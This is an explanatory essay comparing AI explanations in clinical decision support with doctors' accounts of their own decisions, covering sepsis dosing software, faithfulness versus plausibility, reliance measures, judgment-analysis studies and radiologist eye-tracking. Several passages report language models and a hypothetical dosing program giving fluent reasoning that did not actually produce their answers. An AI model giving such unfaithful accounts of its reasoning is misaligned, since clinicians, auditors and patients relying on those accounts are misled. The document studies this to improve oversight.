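# AI explanations in clinical decision support, compared with how clinicians explain their own decisions

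## Clinical decision support and what an explanation is for

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, or information about a particular patient, for a diagnosis or treatment decision. An alert that two drugs on a prescription interact is an old and simple example. Newer systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from the records of past patients, and people expect explanations most often from these systems. Doctors also explain their decisions, in notes, at the bedside and occasionally in court. Researchers can ask whether the reasons given by a doctor or a program match what actually produced the decision.

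Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Doctors give intravenous fluid to raise the blood pressure and, if that is not enough, add vasopressors, which are drugs that tighten the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, explains that more than 40% of patients with septic shock, the severe form of sepsis, die in hospital, and that doctors still disagree about the right balance of the two treatments.

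Researchers at Imperial College London built a program called the AI Clinician to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressors. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The developers took the records of 17,083 intensive care patients with sepsis and divided each stay into four-hour blocks. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 "states", each containing patients who were similar across more than 40 measurements. Reinforcement learning, which uses recorded outcomes to find the actions that tend to lead to better ones, then assigned a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose to each state. For a new patient, the program finds the closest state and displays its doses. A doctor who sees 300 ml/h on the screen can follow the recommendation, ignore it or move only partly towards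 it, and would reasonably want to know why the figure is 300.

### Why many models cannot simply be read

According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), a model can be a black box because a company keeps it secret or because it is too complicated for anyone to follow. Disclosure would end the secrecy but do little about the complexity. A neural network is a very long list of numbers combined layer upon layer, and a doctor could print out every one of them without learning why a patient got a particular answer. Random forests have a milder version of this problem, because each decision tree is readable but the prediction combines hundreds of them.

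Other models are interpretable by design. Their developers restrict the form of the model so that a person can follow the whole calculation, which then serves as the explanation. Examples include a short list of if-then rules, or a score that adds two points for low blood pressure and one for age over 65. Rudin's best-known example comes from criminal justice, where three rules using only age and number of past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial product that needs more than 130 inputs.

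The alternative is to keep the black box and explain it afterwards ("post hoc") with a second procedure that approximates it. Part of Rudin's objection is that if the approximation matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. The approximation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. Even an approximation that reproduces the model's predictions can misrepresent how the model makes them, because it can rely on different inputs that are correlated with the ones the model used. For instance, it might use race where the model used age and criminal record.

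Researchers disagree about how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least for tables of meaningful measurements. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) agrees that simple models should come first in high-stakes clinical settings, but warns that they oversimplify where measurements interact in complicated ways. Rudin's case looks strong for vital signs and blood results but is much harder to make for scans and free text. The label "interpretable" also needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of attention, a component of neural networks whose weights some researchers considered readable until later work cast doubt on this.

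### Kinds of explanation

Feature importance, also called attribution, gives each input a score for how much it pushed the prediction up or down. The AI Clinician has a rudimentary version, which lists the five measurements on which the patient is closest to the average for the assigned state. This list partly explains why the program put the patient in that state, but not why it recommends a high dose for that state.

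A saliency map does a similar job for images. It is a heat map meant to show which parts of an image most affected the output. Rudin objects that it doesn't show what the network did with those parts. In one demonstration, the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially alike on the same photograph of a dog.

Software can also show similar past cases. For some of the cases in their experiment, Nagendran and colleagues showed doctors the spread of doses that other doctors had prescribed to patients in the same clinical state. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that uses past cases in the calculation itself. The program finds the past patients most similar to the new one, estimates the risk of death under twelve combinations of fluid and vasopressor,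 and recommends the one with the lowest risk. But a neural network determines which patients count as similar, and that step remains opaque.

Counterfactuals describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed nurses and physicians a counterfactual for a patient whom a model had placed in the top 5% for risk of deterioration. In this example, the patient would have dropped out of that group with a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less added oxygen and a higher systolic blood pressure.

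Another kind of explanation is text written by a language model, including its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that it writes before or with its answer. This kind reads most like a colleague's account, which makes it appealing but can also make it misleading. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that the way developers train these models favours explanations that sound right over explanations that are accurate. Many researchers still treat the text as accurate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, reviewed 1,000 papers that used chain of thought and found that 14 of the 35 on medical AI relied on it as an account of what the model had done.

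### Plausible, faithful, justified

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision, and plausible if it sounds right to its audience, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg made this distinction for language software, but it applies equally to a consultant explaining a decision on a ward round.

In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman arrives in intensive care with pneumonia and sepsis. Her blood pressure is low, and her lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues run short of oxygen, is high. A program recommends 300 ml/h of fluid, and a panel beside the dose lists low blood pressure, high lactate and poor urine output. Few doctors would object. An engineer then reruns the program with those three values set to normal, and the recommendation stays at 300 ml/h. When the engineer restores them and changes only the referring ward, the recommendation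 falls to 120 ml/h. In the training records, doctors on the original ward gave nearly everyone a lot of fluid, and the model learned that pattern.

The panel was plausible and unfaithful. It may have done this woman no harm, since 300 ml/h could well be a sensible dose. The danger is to the next patient from the same ward, a man with heart failure and normal blood pressure, because that much fluid could flood his lungs. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of language models in clinical decision support, makes the general point that a fluent explanation with no causal link to the answer encourages unsafe generalisation to new cases. The panel is invented, but real software has the same problem. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) found in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* that the reasoning steps of three commercial language models often did not drive their answers to medical questions.

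No doctor could have caught the fault by reading the panel. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that people who judge an explanation by how good it looks are measuring plausibility rather than faithfulness. One test of faithfulness they describe, which is close to what the engineer did, is to erase the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the decision changes. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. If blood pressure and the ward had both affected the dose, a panel that listed only blood pressure would have been partly faithful, and perhaps good enough for some uses.

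Justification is a third idea, easily confused with the other two. A justification consists of reasons that support a decision, whether or not they caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws the same distinction for human action, between reasons that favour an act and reasons that guided the person who did it. Low blood pressure and high lactate do favour giving fluid, so the panel's text was a tolerable justification for the dose, even though it was wrong about where the dose came from. Some designs openly separate the justification from the cause. *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, by Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, considers a medical system in which an opaque model makes the decision and a second algorithm then composes a medical justification for it. This arrangement is not dishonest as long as the screen labels the text as a justification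 written after the decision.

### Four purposes

Whether an unfaithful justification is good enough depends on what it is for. In their editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) ask what an explanation must enable a clinician, patient or healthcare organisation to understand and do. They warn that evidence that an explanation is plausible does not show that it is faithful, that people understand it or that it benefits patients.

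People usually think of an explanation as a way to check a recommendation. US law exempts decision support from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, a professional can "independently review the basis" for what it recommends, as quoted in the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). A doctor with a few minutes needs facts to compare with the patient, and equally needs to know what the program left out. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime and that many judges may not realise it. Similarly, a doctor needs to know whether the program took account of a weak heart. A justification helps a little with checking, because the doctor can see whether the stated facts are true and support the dose, but it would not have exposed the ward.

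An explanation can help users check a model's answers without being faithful to how the model works, so evidence that it improves decisions is not evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would lead them to distrust the wrong answers, even though the highlighting would reveal nothing true about how the model worked.

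Patients instead want a justification that applies to their own case. The woman with pneumonia, or her family, will ask why she is getting so much fluid, and "because of the ward you came from" is not a reason for the dose, even if it accurately describes how the program chose it. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, go further and argue that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct serves trust, fairness and the ability to contest a decision better than transparency does. This seems too strong when it comes to contesting a decision. A patient who suspects that the program treats people from her ward differently needs to know which factors it used, and a good medical argument for the dose would only hinder her.

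Explanations used to find faults in a model must be faithful. Their users are developers and hospital auditors, who can examine data from thousands of patients and have time to run tests. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work in which explanations exposed spurious correlations and "shortcut learning", where a model relies on a convenient signal such as the ward. An unfaithful explanation leads engineers to look for the fault in the wrong place. Barez and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that registers a cyclist as a static sign while its written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead.

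Assigning responsibility comes last, usually after harm. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) states the common position that the clinician, not the model, is responsible for a clinical decision, and concludes that the model must convey why it made its prediction. An inquiry would have to establish both what the doctor saw at the time and what actually produced the advice. If investigators had only the panel the doctor saw, they might blame the doctor for misapplying sound advice, or excuse everyone, when the fault lay in the training data. Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about judges who use predictions of reoffending, suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

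### Following advice too much or too little

Whatever an explanation is for, it affects the patient through what the doctor does next. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Both are behaviors, whereas trust is an attitude. A doctor may distrust a program but follow it anyway for lack of time. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude from the research that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

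For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can count how often people switch to the advised answer. Doses allow a finer measure, the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the woman's doctor first chooses 100 ml/h, sees the recommendation of 300 and settles on 200. The weight is (200 − 100) / (300 − 100), or 0.5. A doctor who stayed at 100 would score 0, and one who adopted 300 would score 1. The score falls below 0 if the doctor moves away from the advice and rises above 1 if the doctor overshoots it. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate.

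People generally move less than halfway toward the advice they are given. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully, Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, cite a meta-analysis with an average weight of 0.39, mostly from laboratory tasks. They also cite a study in which general practitioners estimating the probability of cancer gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.54. These averages can mislead because individual scores tend to cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1. An average of 0.5 could come from ten doctors who all move halfway toward the algorithm's estimate, or from five who ignore it and five who adopt it.

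The weight also doesn't show whether the doctor was right to change the dose. Settling on 200 ml/h was partial overreliance if the correct dose was 100 and partial underreliance if it was 300, but 200 may also have been better than either. In a study by Sivaraman and colleagues, critical care physicians sometimes improved on advice in this way when given a single recommended treatment in complex sepsis cases. Following the recommendation every time would have produced an optimal choice in 31.8% of decisions, but the physicians chose optimally in 56.3%, partly by shifting from a poor recommendation to a neighbouring plan. Without any advice the figure was 47.1%, and the difference from 56.3% was not statistically significant. To score the choices, the researchers first had five sepsis experts rate every possible treatment for every case, because sepsis cases have no established correct answers.

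## Doctors' stated reasons compared with statistical models of their decisions

The engineer in the sepsis example showed that the program's explanation was wrong by changing one input at a time and watching the dose. This test is hard to use on a doctor, who would recognise the patient the second time and guess the purpose of the test. Psychologists instead show one doctor a long series of invented patients who differ in many ways at once. They work out how much each difference affected the doctor's decisions across the series, and then ask the doctor which differences mattered.

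In judgment analysis, researchers infer from a doctor's decisions how much weight the doctor gives each cue, meaning each item of information about a patient. The inferred weights are the doctor's tacit policy, the weights the doctor reports are the stated policy, and self-insight is how closely the two match. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, called the resulting models paramorphic, meaning that they reproduce the pattern of someone's judgments without describing the thoughts behind them.

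### How the method works

The fullest example is *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995). In 1993, the researchers recruited 35 general practitioners (GPs) in and around Plymouth and studied when the GPs would prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs, a treatment that doctors still disagreed about.

Each doctor saw the same 130 imaginary patients on a portable computer, one per screen, with values for 13 cues. These included cholesterol level, age, blood pressure, smoking, diabetes, family history of heart disease, and whether the patient wanted the drug. The researchers generated the values at random and kept the correlation between any two cues below 0.20. With real patients, the doctors' reasons would be harder to separate, because older people tend to have higher blood pressure and harder arteries. If a doctor treats all of them, nobody can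 tell which of the three facts prompted the prescription.

The doctor then clicks on a line from 0% to 100% to show how likely he or she would be to prescribe, and the next patient appears. After 130 clicks the researchers fit a separate regression equation for each doctor:

likelihood of prescribing = b₀ + b₁ × cholesterol + b₂ × blood pressure + … + b₁₃ × personality

The fitting procedure finds the values of b that bring the equation's predictions closest to the doctor's answers. Because the cues come in different units, the researchers standardise the weights. A standardised weight of 0.3 means that when the cue rises by one standard deviation, the doctor's answer rises by 0.3 of a standard deviation. A weight of zero means the cue had no influence, and a negative weight means it made the doctor less likely to prescribe. R² is the share of the variation in the doctor's answers that the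 whole equation accounts for.

Finally, the researcher asked each doctor which way each cue had influenced their decisions and how much it had mattered, on a scale from 0 to 10. The questions were about the decisions the doctor had just made, not good practice in general, so a mismatch between the answers and the equation counts as a mistake about the doctor's own behaviour.

### What the Plymouth doctors said and did

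Thirty-three doctors produced usable decisions and 34 gave ratings. For nine of the 13 cues, the results were as follows.

| Cue | Doctors who said it made them more / less likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors with a significant weight, more / less likely (of 33) | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 / 0 | 31 / 0 | 0.38 |
| Patient wants treatment | 27 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 0.17 |
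| Diabetes | 28 / 3 | 20 / 2 | 0.15 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 0.09 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 0.06 |
| High blood pressure | 27 / 5 | 7 / 1 | 0.06 |
| Personality | 7 / 7 | 2 / 0 | 0.00 |
| Overweight | 5 / 21 | 0 / 8 | −0.07 |
| Smoking | 11 / 19 | 3 / 11 | −0.09 |

Cholesterol ranked first in both the doctors' ratings and the statistical models of their decisions. The ratings and models differed most clearly on family history. Nearly every doctor said that it had made them more likely to prescribe, with a median rating of 7 out of 10, but it had a significant effect on the decisions of only seven doctors. Diabetes had the same median rating, even though it had a significant effect on the decisions of 22 doctors, making 20 more likely to prescribe and two less likely.

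Evans and colleagues plotted doctors' ratings of each cue against the cue's weight in the statistical models of their decisions, and the points formed a triangle. Cues that a doctor rated near zero usually had weights near zero, but the weights of highly rated cues ranged from large to zero. A doctor's report of ignoring a cue was therefore fairly reliable, unlike a report of using one.

Smoking was a different case because the doctors openly disagreed about policy. It raises the risk of heart disease, which is a reason to treat, but 19 doctors said they were less likely to prescribe to smokers. Some thought the drug was a waste of money given the damage from cigarettes, others wanted to withhold it until the patient gave up smoking, and a common view amounted to "why help someone who is unwilling to help themselves?" These reasons are frank and not very flattering, so a wish to look good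 seems a poor explanation on its own for the doctors' over-claiming elsewhere. Evans and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors knew which risk factors mattered medically but could not weigh so many at once.

In a doctoral thesis from the same project, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) repeated the exercise with two other decisions: whether to prescribe preventive drugs for migraine and whether to prescribe hormone replacement therapy. The same triangular pattern appeared each time. In all three tasks, about four cues significantly influenced the average doctor. For individual doctors, the correlation between stated and inferred weights averaged between 0.66 and 0.69, a substantial but far from perfect match.

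### What 130 cases can and cannot detect

"No significant effect" is a statement about a test, and it is worth working out how sensitive this test was. When cues are nearly uncorrelated, the standard error of a standardised weight is roughly

standard error = √((1 − R²) / (n − k − 1))

where n is the number of cases and k the number of cues. Harries reports an average R² of 0.42 for the cholesterol task. Taking 0.4 gives √(0.6 / 116), or 0.072. A weight is significant at the usual 5% level if it lies about 1.98 standard errors from zero, so it has to exceed about 0.14.

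A weight of 0.14 is not negligible. Suppose a doctor's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the three levels of family history (none, a second-degree relative, a first-degree relative) are equally common. The doctor would then be about 9 percentage points more likely to prescribe to someone whose parent had heart disease than to someone with no family history. The study would miss a true influence of that size about half the time.

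The average weight for family history was 0.06. The test would flag about four of the 33 doctors if they all had a true weight of 0.06, and about nine if they all had a true weight of 0.10. It flagged seven. The results are therefore consistent with all the Plymouth doctors having used family history a little. The group average supports this reading, since Harries gives the standard deviation of the 33 weights as 0.10, which puts their mean more than three standard errors above zero.

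The claim that doctors "used" only four cues is therefore too strong. Part of the triangle is also overstated, because a cue that a doctor used slightly but denied using would also have been counted as unused.

The doctors probably did take family history into account, but they still greatly overstated its importance. Their median ratings were 7 for family history and 9 for cholesterol. If the true weights had been in the same proportion, family history would have had a weight of about 0.30, which a test this sensitive would have detected in practically every doctor.

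### Other doctors and other decisions

Besides counting significant cues, researchers can measure self-insight by putting a doctor's stated weights into an equation and checking how well it predicts the doctor's decisions. This avoids the problem of statistical power, because no single weight has to be statistically significant.

*Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) reviews work comparing the stated reasons of specialists in rheumatoid arthritis with statistical models of their judgments. Regression equations for 89 rheumatologists accounted for 73% of the variation in their judgments. The weights the doctors said they gave each cue accounted for only about 40%, no better than giving every cue the same weight. According to Harries's account of the study, 49 of the 89 would have described their judgments more accurately by saying they weighted all the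 cues equally.

An equation fitted to a doctor's judgments has an unfair advantage over the doctor's stated policy when both are tested on those same judgments, because it partly fits chance variation in them. Testing both on new patients is fairer. Kirwan and colleagues report one such test, in which the equations explained 88% of the variation and the doctors' stated policies explained 34%, even though the doctors had described their policies after finishing all their judgments. The test seems to have involved only four doctors, according to Harries's list of earlier studies, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the size of the gap.

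Two rheumatologists who worked in the same department and shared the same patients gave similar accounts of how they judged the severity of the disease, but they disagreed systematically about certain patients. Comparing their accounts could not have revealed why, but equations fitted to their judgments of 50 written cases did. One doctor relied heavily on the patient's own overall rating of the illness, and the other ignored it completely.

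Two GPs stated the rules they used to diagnose middle ear infection from the look of the eardrum. Their stated rules implied that they would agree on 80% of cases, while the rules inferred from their diagnoses implied 58%. In Harries's study, the GPs' stated policies on cholesterol drugs were also more alike than their tacit ones. Doctors seem to agree on how they should decide, but to depart from it in different ways.

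If so, discussing a disagreement should not help much, and in one small experiment it didn't. Two clinicians wanted to coordinate which patients they would admit to a trial. Their judgments of 90 written cases had a correlation of 0.63. After they spent an hour discussing their decisions in detail, they judged 30 more cases, and the correlation was 0.64. They then spent an hour looking at graphs of the weights inferred from their decisions, and the correlation rose to 0.76. This is only suggestive, because there were just two participants and the graphs came after the discussion, so the second hour might have helped however they spent it.

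*Physicians' tacit and stated policies for determining patient benefit and referral* (Beckstead, Pezzo and colleagues, 2013) appears to be the most recent direct comparison of doctors' stated and tacit policies. Thirty-six Canadian physicians judged 32 hypothetical heart patients for cardiac rehabilitation, a programme that helps people recover after heart surgery. The patients varied in gender, age, type of procedure, muscle or joint pain, and motivation. The physicians' insight into their own policies was again modest. On the whole they judged women less likely than men to benefit, and about one in three physicians was unaware of their own bias.

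Most of the mistakes in Plymouth were GPs naming influences that had hardly affected their decisions, whereas some of these physicians failed to name one that had. This is more worrying, because a colleague or patient can at least question a reason that is stated. Low statistical power is also a weaker objection here, since a study with only 32 cases per physician is more likely to miss a real gender effect than to produce a false one. But the finding does limit the reassuring part of the Plymouth results. A doctor's claim to have ignored a cue may be trustworthy when the cue is the patient's occupation and much less so when it is the patient's sex.

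Researchers still use the method, though often to answer other questions. For example, *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* found that Irish GPs gave more weight to biomedical signs when judging the severity of a patient's chronic back pain, and more to motivation and self-esteem when judging the risk of future disability.

### Whether the equations miss the real reasoning

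Experts commonly object that they interpret cues in light of one another rather than adding them up, which an equation with a fixed weight for each cue cannot represent. For example, a GP might consider family history only when cholesterol is borderline, and then let it add 20 points to the likelihood of prescribing. If a quarter of the patients are borderline, the average effect is 5 points, which may well not be statistically significant in the regression. But a GP who says "family history matters a lot to me" would be right about the borderline patients.

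In 1968, Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer studied radiologists who judged from X-ray signs whether stomach ulcers were malignant. They used analysis of variance, which can detect whether the effect of one sign depends on the presence of another. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) reports that the radiologists did combine signs in this way in many instances, but that it made little difference overall. Adding up the separate effects of the signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses.

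What counts as "little difference" depends on the measure, however, as Slovic went on to show with two stockbrokers who each rated 128 invented companies. Combinations of factors explained only 7% of the variance in one broker's ratings and 5% in the other's. When Slovic instead measured how far each factor or combination shifted the average rating, combinations made up 27% and 19% of the total effect. Variance depends on squared effects, which makes large influences look larger and small ones smaller. If one factor moves a rating by 2 points and another by 1, their shares are 67% and 33% before squaring but 80% and 20% after.

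Squaring the weights also affects how good self-insight appears. The first broker's account of his own weights was extremely close to the truth on the plain scale but far from it on the squared one. Some of the poor self-insight reported in this literature may therefore result from squaring. This criticism mostly does not apply to the Plymouth result, because standardised regression weights are not squared. Even the broker with good insight showed the Plymouth problem to some degree. He had chosen 11 factors as the minimum he needed, with an elaborate rationale for each, but only six had a significant effect of their own.

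Other evidence also suggests that clinical judgment is not purely additive. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalyzed a classic data set in which clinicians judged mental disorder from patients' score profiles on a personality questionnaire. Models that accounted for how widely a patient's scores were scattered fitted the clinicians' judgments better than the linear model did.

The studies differ in how much room they leave for hidden reasoning. The equations for the rheumatologists predicted 88% of the variation in new cases, which leaves very little. The average Plymouth equation left 58% unexplained. Some of that could reflect complicated reasoning, but a good deal of it is probably inconsistency. Harries notes that when people in such studies judge the same case twice, their two answers typically correlate at about 0.7. At that level, no fixed rule of any form could explain more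 than about 70% of the variation.

Harries also tested whether the triangular pattern was an artefact of linear modelling and rejected this explanation, partly because doctors overrated cues however well a linear equation fitted their decisions. If the pattern arose because doctors combined cues in ways the equations missed, those with well-fitting equations should have appeared to describe their own use of cues more accurately. The pattern also appeared on the migraine task, where the equations explained 64% of the variation in decisions.

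*Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a study protocol on inappropriate treatment, notes that a linear model does not necessarily show what the physician was thinking, but can show which cues affected the judgment. This is enough to check whether a stated reason had an effect.

### Whether written patients stand in for real ones

GPs in the studies that Kirwan and colleagues review pointed out, some with irritation, that reading 13 lines of text on a screen differs from a consultation. Direct comparisons of judgments on paper with judgments of real patients are moderately reassuring. Rheumatologists who had examined patients later judged the same findings on paper, and in a typical case the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9. Agreement was poorer for middle ear infections, where much depends on what the doctor sees.

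Yang and Thompson (2016), in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, asked 34 experienced nurses and 63 students to judge whether 25 patients were at risk of sudden deterioration, first on paper and then using a computerised mannequin with a bedside monitor. The cues had broadly similar weights in the two settings. Consciousness, for example, had a relative weight of 0.245 on paper and 0.236 with the mannequin. But the experienced nurses paid substantially more attention to breathing rate with the mannequin. Weights inferred from paper cases therefore reflect someone's general habits fairly well, but are less reliable for any particular cue.

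The cues are uncorrelated by design, so better equipment would not make them realistic. Doctors learn from patients whose problems tend to occur together. Harries describes work in which students judged possible room-mates, and their stated weights matched their inferred weights more closely when the cues were correlated as they are in life. The uncorrelated cues may therefore explain some of the gap between stated and inferred weights in Plymouth.

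Written cases may also make doctors' explanations look more faithful than they are in practice, because each case states the findings ("hardened arteries: yes"). In practice the doctor has to decide whether a finding is there, and that decision can depend on the diagnosis the doctor already has in mind. In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, researchers gave radiologists difficult chest films with invented histories that suggested either a lung infection or a normal chest. The histories changed both the diagnoses and the features the radiologists reported seeing on the film. A radiologist who says "I diagnosed an infection because of these markings" may have noticed the markings partly because they already suspected an infection. Judgment analysis with prepared cues can't detect this kind of unfaithful explanation.

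### Whether doctors know more than they can put into numbers

The doctors may have known their own policies but had trouble expressing them on the rating scale. Rating 13 influences from 0 to 10 is an unusual task, and people are bad at estimating correlations even in data unrelated to themselves.

Difficulty expressing weights as numbers does not seem to explain the mismatch between doctors' stated and inferred weights. If it did, doctors should still rank the cues correctly, but Harries found that the average rank correlation between stated and inferred weights was 0.59 for cholesterol drugs and 0.64 for migraine, no better than before. A general difficulty with scales should also affect all cues alike, but the doctors consistently over-rated particular ones. Other studies found the same limited insight when doctors stated their rules in words during interviews.

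About ten months after the original task, Harries tested whether the doctors could recognise their own policies, which is easier than describing them. Harries showed them bar charts of their own and their colleagues' policies and asked them to pick the three most likely to be their own. Guessing would have succeeded 25% of the time. For cholesterol drugs, 17 of 30 doctors included the chart of their tacit policy, the one modelled statistically from their decisions, and 18 of 30 included the chart of their stated policy. For migraine, 12 of 30 included each. Harries and colleagues later published this work in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), where they stress that the GPs were no better at identifying their stated policies than the statistical ones.

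Doctors recognised their tacit policies as readily as their stated ones, but this may not show self-knowledge. If recognising and describing a tacit policy drew on the same self-knowledge, the doctors who recognised theirs should have described it better than the others had, but the difference was not significant. The doctors who recognised their stated policies tended to have policies that resembled the other charts, which should have made the task harder. Harries suggests that they may have been choosing the chart that looked most like accepted good practice. A doctor who had described accepted good practice ten months earlier would then succeed without remembering that description or having any insight into their own decisions.

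In another of Harries's experiments, 30 GPs made prescribing decisions on a computer that hid the value of each cue until they asked for it, which showed which cues they attended to. Their earlier ratings of the cues' importance resembled the pattern of what they chose to look at, but not the pattern of what influenced their decisions.

A doctor who opens the family history remembers doing so and can report it honestly. But people do not directly experience how far a piece of information shifts a decision, so the doctor would have to work that out by comparing dozens of cases. Harries also found support for a second source of doctors' stated reasons, an ideal of what should matter, which would guide both what doctors look up and what they later say. The two explanations are hard to separate and may both be right. On either one, a doctor who says "I took your father's heart attack into account"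 probably did look at it and think it relevant. That would satisfy a patient who wanted to know that the doctor had not overlooked it, but an auditor trying to find out why two similar patients got different prescriptions at the same practice would need to examine the decisions themselves.

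## What clinicians look at, say and record while deciding

In Harries's last experiment, the GPs had to ask the computer for each cue, so they could at least remember having looked at the family history. A radiologist reading a scan moves their eyes three or four times a second, mostly without deciding to, so their account of the search may be wrong about what they looked at as well as what influenced them. Researchers can compare this account with an independent record from an eye tracker, a camera that follows where the eyes point.

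### What a glance picks up

In 1975, Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds each. The eyes normally rest on a single spot for about that long, so the radiologists had no time to search. They still detected about 70% of the lesions, though they did better with unlimited viewing time.

*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes a similar experiment with 300-millisecond views. Detection fell by half when a lung nodule (a small lump) lay five degrees from where the eyes were aimed, about the width of three fingers at arm's length. The usual model of expert reading therefore has two stages, a quick impression of the whole image followed by close inspection of the places that look suspicious.

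A first impression can therefore influence which findings a radiologist later gives as reasons, much as the invented patient histories did in the chest film experiment. A radiologist who calls a nodule worrying because of its ragged edge may have examined the edge only because the film already looked abnormal.

### Looking at a tumour without reporting it

Radiologists also miss tumours that are plainly visible once someone points them out. In *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 17 people at a radiology conference as they read 80 mammograms, 60 of which contained a cancerous mass. Six readers specialised in mammography and seven were trainee radiologists. Each reader clicked on a mass or declared the breast normal, and the first click ended the case.

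The researchers sorted the misses with a scheme that Kundel and colleagues devised in 1978. A miss is a search error if the eyes never landed on or near the mass, a recognition error if they rested there for less than 480 milliseconds in total, and a decision error if they stayed longer. Of all the misses, 34% were search errors, 27% recognition errors and 39% decision errors. When Wolfe and colleagues left out the cases in which a reader had ended the search early by clicking on the wrong spot, decision errors rose to 50% and the other two fell to 25% each.

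In half of these simpler misses, the reader had looked at the mass for about half a second or more. The conditions were artificial. Readers viewed reduced images on a laptop screen, and three in four cases had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in real screening. Readers found only about 60% of the masses and wrongly marked about half of the normal breasts. The split between kinds of error is probably more reliable than the error rate, because earlier studies of chest X-rays and mammograms found similar splits, although one of those studies was based on just eight missed cancers.

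Gaze cannot establish that a reader considered a spot and rejected it, although the term "decision error" suggests this. Wolfe and colleagues recount an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched a lung scan for nodules. The experimenters had inserted a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. 83% of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, and most of those who missed it had looked at it or close to it. It is hard to believe that they considered it and rejected it. In the mammogram study, too, even when a reader's eyes were within two degrees of a mass, they moved onto it within the next three jumps only about a third of the time.

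If a missed cancer leads to a complaint, an eye-tracking record could show that the radiologist never looked at an area they say they checked. But a record showing that their eyes rested on the tumour for a full second would not disprove their claim that they never noticed it.

Clinicians' eyes may respond to things they never become aware of. In *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025) had six experienced radiologists search 18 chest CT scans for lung nodules. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules on average. Yet their eyes stayed longer on the nodules they missed than on the same places in normal scans (228 milliseconds against 175), and their pupils were slightly larger. Six people without medical training showed no significant difference on either measure.

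DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that the radiologists detected the nodules non-consciously. The longer gaze suggests that training had made their eyes sensitive to something in the missed nodules. The evidence that they were unaware of those nodules is weaker, because a radiologist might notice a faint spot, take it for a blood vessel and move on within a quarter of a second without reporting it. The pupil measurements also look fragile, because the untrained group's averages differed by about three times as much as the radiologists' did, in the opposite direction, and that difference was not significant.

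### How much of the image, and in what order

*Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules* measured how much of the lung 13 radiologists searched, using 40 lung CT images with artificial 5 mm nodules inserted at random positions. The researchers counted lung tissue as searched if it was within about 3 cm of a point where the radiologist looked. By that definition, the radiologists searched 26.7% of the lung on average, in a little over three minutes, although a report that mentions no other nodules seems to imply that someone looked everywhere.

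The percentage depends heavily on the radius. The review *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* compares this result with the 69% found in a similar study, and suggests that the two studies may have defined the field of central vision differently. In both studies, nobody directly examined a good deal of the lung.

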